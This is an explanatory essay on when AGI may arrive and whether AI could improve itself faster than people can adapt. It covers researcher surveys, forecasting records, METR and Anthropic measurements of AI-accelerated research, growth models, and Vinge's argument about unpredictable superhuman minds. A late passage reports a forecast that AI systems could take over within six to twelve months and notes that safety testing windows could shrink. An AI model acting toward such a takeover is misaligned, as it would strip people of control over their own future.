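*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That is 19 years earlier than the date in the 2016 survey, which was 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

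However, when the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an even larger gap in the 2023 round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people who think of particular jobs, such as nursing or judging, notice obstacles that they miss when asked about "every task". Either way, few respondents can have had a settled date in mind, since a change of wording moved the answer by decades.

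The AI Impacts sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to and whose staff tend to expect faster progress. The survey's answers were also nearly two years old by late 2026.

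The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May 2026. It set a high bar for AGI:

- The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks.
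- It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without mentioning this assumption. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

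The panellists were also predicting each other's opinions, which might lag behind the facts. According to a reader's comments on *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel by the Forecasting Research Institute, critics objected when the institute presented such answers as plain probabilities, and it then corrected its wording.

By a lower standard, some researchers think that AGI is already here. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that it exists and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must think that AGI needs a breakthrough and also that it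 exists or will within five years. The sample is small, but it shows that people who think a breakthrough is necessary don't always think AGI is far off.

The same caution applies to a much-quoted survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional association. For a March 2025 report, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was not about when AGI would arrive. It's also unclear what now counts as a current approach, since companies have come to rely much more on rewarding models for correct answers and on giving them longer to work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) cites the AAAI report and adds that language models showed no sign of improving as they had in 2022 and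 2023, a claim that now looks wrong.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions about general AI. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a simple conversation test and a mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car from its instructions. Brooks could reasonably expect weakly general AI long before a system that meets the harder standard.

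### Forecasts of a few years

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known short-timeline forecast in April 2025. In its scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027, and becomes superintelligent later that year. The group thought this was more likely to happen in 2027 than in any other single year, although some members thought it would probably come later.

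At first, progress seemed to fall behind the AI 2027 scenario. At the end of 2025, the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent reported. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

The group's forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group's forecasters all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company would choose such an AI over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,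 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Some former sceptics partly changed their minds, mainly because of a report published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI there was improving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Two weeks after METR's report, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), in the defence magazine Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

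Others revised their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks much of the sudden alarm came from people who should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that staff at AI companies generally took rapid growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers see systems before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but their employers also need investors to believe in fast progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as an internal goal for an automated AI researcher, though he has admitted that the company could fail, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression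 May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

### Where systems stand in late 2026

Forecasters have relied heavily on METR's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

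Forecasters therefore estimate longer horizons indirectly. One method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points. Epoch AI puts the recent rise at about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. Benjamin Todd used a similar index from Anthropic and estimated that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But his estimate assumes that the relationship between score and horizon holds for tasks longer than METR can measure properly.

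Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these numbers are a poor guide to real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam attributes much of the gap to the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

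Even on tidy tasks, 80% success is far below what an employer would call reliable. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes would correspond to a 99% horizon of only about eight minutes. Real failures don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation helps show why Marcus and Karpathy care so much about reliability.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of work than programming. Experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, models will complete most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. "Success" here means work of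 minimally sufficient quality, so even 97% would not amount to superintelligence. Mertens and colleagues also found little sign of sudden jumps, which should make it somewhat easier for people to adapt.

None of these measures tests whether a machine can learn a job over several months or come up with a theory as valuable as Galois's, and it would be rash to infer either from a time horizon.

### The record of past forecasts

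Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this among many similar failures. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The newsletter Telling the Future cites Vinge's 1993 paper, which said that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not.

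This record looks damning partly because forecasts that expect a machine too early are easier to prove wrong than those that expect it too late. Simon was plainly wrong by 1985, but someone who says that AGI is a thousand years away cannot be proved wrong until it exists. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that superhuman AI might be thousands of years off. He later admitted, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he should have taken more seriously the chance of AI transforming civilisation within a decade. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, but they did it in nineteen.

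Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test because they can be wrong in either direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a set from an earlier survey of AI experts and found six too early and six too late.

Recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that figure before the survey closed. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. By September, the best score was 94%.

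Forecasts about mathematical research missed by even more. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Mathematicians have yet to validate it fully, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, as Todd notes. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had also proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in Lean. If even one of these proofs holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

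Sceptics can fairly reply that most of these forecasts concern test scores and proofs, which companies train their models to improve. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. This gives some support to Brooks's view that deployment is slow, but much less to the view that the machines themselves are far off, because new technology can take years to spread.

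The heads of AI companies have tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger covers only a few high-profile predictions, and by September it had settled only five, one of which was correct. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months.

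A March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good test of that rule. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and the ledger lists this as another miss. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's own software. Reaching that level therefore took up to twenty months, even at Anthropic.

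## Could AI improve itself faster than people can adjust?

If superintelligence arrives in 2034, how much warning people get will depend on whether AI speeds up AI research. At the usual pace of research, they will see it coming for years, but if AI speeds up the research, most of the progress could come in the last few months. Whether a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much research speeds up when AI improves, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, though I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

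### How the loop works

The feedback loop has three steps:

1. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The research produces better AI.
3. The better AI does more of the research, or does it faster, and the cycle starts again.

Research improves AI partly by raising its algorithmic efficiency, so a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that engineers in 2026 could match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with about one seven-hundredth of the training it originally took.

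Using AI to improve AI does not necessarily make progress accelerate out of control. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without this happening. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. They point out that automating research does not guarantee this. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow because the remaining ideas were too hard to find.

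### The standard model

The usual way to make this question precise comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, and three co-authors applied it to AI in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord explains their version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026).

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then

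c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. The return to effort is λ, which is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 62%. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder each advance makes the next. If β is 0.5, then every time A doubles, the same number of researchers make progress about 29% more slowly.

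When λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth speeds up. When λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 40 months |
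| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When λ − β is 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months, including 12 months for the first, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. When λ − β is −0.5, the same thousandfold gain takes a lifetime. AI does all the research in both cases, so knowing that research is fully automated helps very little in predicting how fast the software will improve.

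Ord points out that the model omits an important possibility, that each AI could become more intelligent. A measures efficiency, so only the amount of AI labour explodes. A company would end up with a vast number of researchers, each about as able as the ones it started with. People could in principle understand any of their results, but might not do so in time or get through them all. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

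### Why the curve would bend

One reason A would not really become infinite is that research takes time. Ord's "generation time" is the time it takes to get from one AI to the improved AI that does the next round of research. If this never falls below a month, there are at most twelve rounds in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year. It may be enormous, since growth can be much faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

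Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1985 how AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate. Suppose that AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the infinite series is over in four years. But some steps can't shrink like this. Ord gives the example of new machinery for printing chips, which can take decades to develop, while better methods for training a model take months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

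The other reason is that A may have a ceiling. The simplest equation for growth with a ceiling is

rate of change of A = kA − kA²/K

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is a tiny fraction of K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops, which gives an S-shaped curve. Ord expects something similar if AI takes over its own research. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate once the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off.

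It would be hard to tell in advance where the curve will bend. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we assume a formula for the rest of the curve. Even growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month are compatible with a curve that never reaches infinity.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against an intelligence explosion. He mainly argues that good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the whole process, and resources are finite.

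Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research, as economists have found in industries from farming to semiconductors. The standard model already includes this effect, as β. But better AI automatically produces more researchers to tackle the harder problems, which better technology in an ordinary industry doesn't do. So the objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ, and that has to be measured.

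Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest, roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Ord's discussion of chess suggests a reply, which is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten each time. The same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds, and nobody has established which kind of scale is right for intelligence.

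The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if it makes that one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the neglected part slows it down. A shortage of chips could also limit progress. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand times as many AI researchers would not get a thousand times as much done if they had to share the same chips. Some evidence also suggests that new algorithms help most in very large training runs. If so, they would be of limited use to a company that couldn't get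 more chips.

One reply is that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. Davidson and his co-authors showed that this wider economic loop can, in principle, sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone is too weak. But building factories and power stations takes years, and people can refuse to have them nearby. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

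Everyone agrees that finite resources will stop growth at some point, but it matters how far above human ability that point is. If the ceiling on efficiency is a thousand times today's level, the case where λ − β is 0.5 still reaches it in 40 months, and the levelling off after that would be little comfort.

Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-curve and say that nobody knows when the slowdown would begin. They describe recursive improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Engineers might also scale up existing methods, discover a new paradigm for AI, or combine many AI systems into a collective that is more capable than any of its members. These pathways face frictions of their own:

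- Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make roughly tenfold growth in "effective compute". Investors may not be able to keep up their part for long.
- Companies may run out of high-quality training data, though models might replace it with data from their own practice.
- Each further step in ability may need exponentially more computing power. Tenfold growth every year would then produce only steady, linear progress.
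- More advanced models may cost much more to run.

Adding more AI systems to a collective brings diminishing returns, which the standard model includes in λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with AI agents working in parallel and finds that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In some experiments the gains may stop altogether. That would make λ small, at least for the hardest research. But he admits that the experimental data are thin, and many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest there is.

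### How strong is the loop?

Davidson has suggested that automated research might increase AI capabilities a thousandfold in a single year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The article also cites interviews in which AI researchers put the possible speed-up at between two and 20 times. Both estimates describe what would happen after AI could replace top researchers, so there is no direct evidence to check them against.

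Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining. It is if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1

where each term is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and get about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, one extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

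The real figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably exaggerating. They conclude the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

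This is a useful calculation, but I wouldn't rely on the answer. They say they have almost no evidence about the middle term. The return to research is also uncertain. They assume software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that it rises tenfold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the measured gain of 9%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But if the staff were only twice as productive, the measured gain would be about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it might not show a recent increase.

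In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Naam accepts that AI will eventually do research on its own, but he doubts that this will overcome diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He relies partly on the OpenAI data behind the short research horizons described earlier. OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and research that takes months involves many such tasks.

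The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports their finding that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI was useless at mathematics until quite recently, and that AI research, like mathematics, rewards enormous persistence in trying out fairly simple ideas. If he is right, AI could contribute far more next year than last year's measured contribution suggests. But an AI can check a proof in Lean in moments, whereas testing an idea about training may require an expensive training run.

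### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Naam points out that Anthropic's graph shows no tasks that AI completed entirely on its own.

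These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for speed, which is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

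In its main investigation, METR estimated the doubling described earlier more precisely. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR put the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

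There are several reasons for caution:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR raised both problems itself, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.
- Staff using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and a company where everyone works faster may still be waiting for the same experiments to finish.
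- Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying they kept other companies from learning how to speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

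In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the publicly released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores are evidence that progress is faster, but they don't show that AI progress is causing further progress. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout the period, and nobody outside the company knows what would have happened if it had stopped. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

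Anthropic then changed its official finding from no doubling in August to a doubling in November, but the November finding is partly a forecast. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that these statements are compatible because the filing relied on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

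### Months, years or decades

In the fastest case in the table, people would have months to adjust, and eventually less. After the tenth doubling, the remaining doublings take about 39 days in total, so a six-week safety test would still be running when the model reached infinity. A minimum generation time would prevent this in practice, but if that minimum were a month, staff would have only a month to test each AI before it started work on its successor. Zvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. This is one expert's forecast and goes well beyond anything METR measured.

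AI's self-improvement seems more likely to play out over years if AI multiplies the pace of research without making it accelerate forever. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year, with no explosion. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts how Claude went from a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo in late 2023 to a system that could reportedly program for more than 30 hours by late 2025. A change of that size would take one year at twice that pace and about ten weeks at ten times the pace. A university could rewrite a course in a year, but it would struggle to do so every ten weeks.

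The pace of change would probably also differ between fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to speed up first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and later on messier work. Mathematicians might have months to adjust to changes that reach hospitals years later.

If diminishing returns slow AI's self-improvement enough, people could have decades to adjust to each large gain in ability. But existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms will cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. People would have plenty of time to understand what such a machine could do, but they would have far more of its work to read.

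## Can anyone foresee what a superhuman machine would do?

Vinge thought people would have no idea what a superhuman machine was going to do. If he was right, even decades of warning would be of limited use. He called the arrival of such a machine a singularity because it is the point where "our models must be discarded", and he said science fiction writers were the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future".

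### Vinge's argument

Vinge ran into this problem while trying to write a story. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the letter appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI.

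Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls this verdict silly, since Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. A writer can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build one. She can also have a brilliant character win a war and leave out the plan, or spend a month on a remark that the character makes in a second. But she can't write a better plan than any she could think of. Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that writers of hard science fiction often introduce something into a story just to keep its world intelligible. In his own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy.

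The general argument is short:

1. Suppose that you could always predict exactly what a cleverer mind would do in your position.
2. Then you could do the same thing yourself, and you would do just as well.
3. So the other mind would not be cleverer than you after all.

Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

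The argument is sound, but it rules out only predicting every move, not foreseeing anything at all. A club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, such as recapturing a queen, and still lose because of the few she can't guess. The argument also doesn't apply to very simple games like noughts and crosses, where nobody can be superhuman because ordinary people already know the best play.

Deep Blue's programmers could have worked out its moves by following the program by hand, if they had lived long enough. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculation. The person would be too slow, but Vinge's argument doesn't show that any part of the calculation is beyond human comprehension.

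Vinge also wrote that a machine like the one Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. A rabbit has no idea why a farmer is putting up a fence. How well the analogy applies depends on whether people would be just as unable to understand the machine's actions.

### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Yudkowsky accepts that people can't predict a cleverer mind's moves but thinks they can often predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived across the city and took a completely different route.

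A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, objects that being able to predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it has nothing to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 heads. Unlike the prediction about coins, though, a prediction about a chess game doesn't follow from the odds for each step.

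In an example from Arbital, you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think every legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. This is because you also know that Deep Blue is good at choosing moves that lead to a win, which your probabilities don't capture. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered.

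Chess ratings put numbers on this. If a player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose a chess spectator rated 1500 watches another 1500-rated player face opponents of different strengths. If the opponent is also rated 1500, she has no idea who will win, but she can guess many of the moves because she would play them herself. If the opponent is rated 2300, she can be almost certain who will win, but more of the winning moves will surprise her. The rating formula doesn't measure her surprise; that claim rests on Vinge's argument that if she could predict all the moves, she would be a 2300 player too.

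A rating is also a rough summary of skill. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a story in which a character describes a rating gap as many small differences in skill, most of which favor the higher-rated player. A player rated 400 points higher might still be worse at certain endgames, so it's safer to predict the result of a match than what will happen in one unusual position.

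### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that people who discussed the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In September 1998 the discussion moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology, for two weeks of open argument. Vinge noticed that most people he had met before doubted that anyone could build a superhuman machine, whereas this group mainly doubted that it would be unknowable.

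Hanson himself objected on economic grounds to Vinge's expectation that cleverer minds would make progress explode. He argued that a one-time gain in intelligence makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't by itself make the economy grow faster from then on. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. He also pointed out that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to reach his own ideas about superhuman minds, such as that they might copy and merge parts of themselves. Hanson complained that calling the subject "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking about it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the word that way.

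Economics seems likely to apply to any group of agents that want scarce things and have to compete or trade for them. It would be less useful for predicting a machine that had no rivals. Even a good economist can say more about how fast an economy might grow than about what anyone will invent.

The physicists at the symposium added other constraints. Gregory Benford, who also writes science fiction, remarked that superhuman minds still won't travel faster than light. Michael Nielsen gave the example of quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. So people can discover new limits on future technology, including a superintelligence's, without inventing it. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state clearly and measure might be attainable after a singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had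 found exceptions.

Chaos is another limit of this kind. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown roughly 240 million times, so an error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball is bouncing off. No amount of intelligence would help a machine predict the thirteenth bounce. The paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the argument that extra intelligence brings only limited benefits in an unpredictable environment. These limits rule out some things a superhuman machine might do, but they don't tell us what it would do within them.

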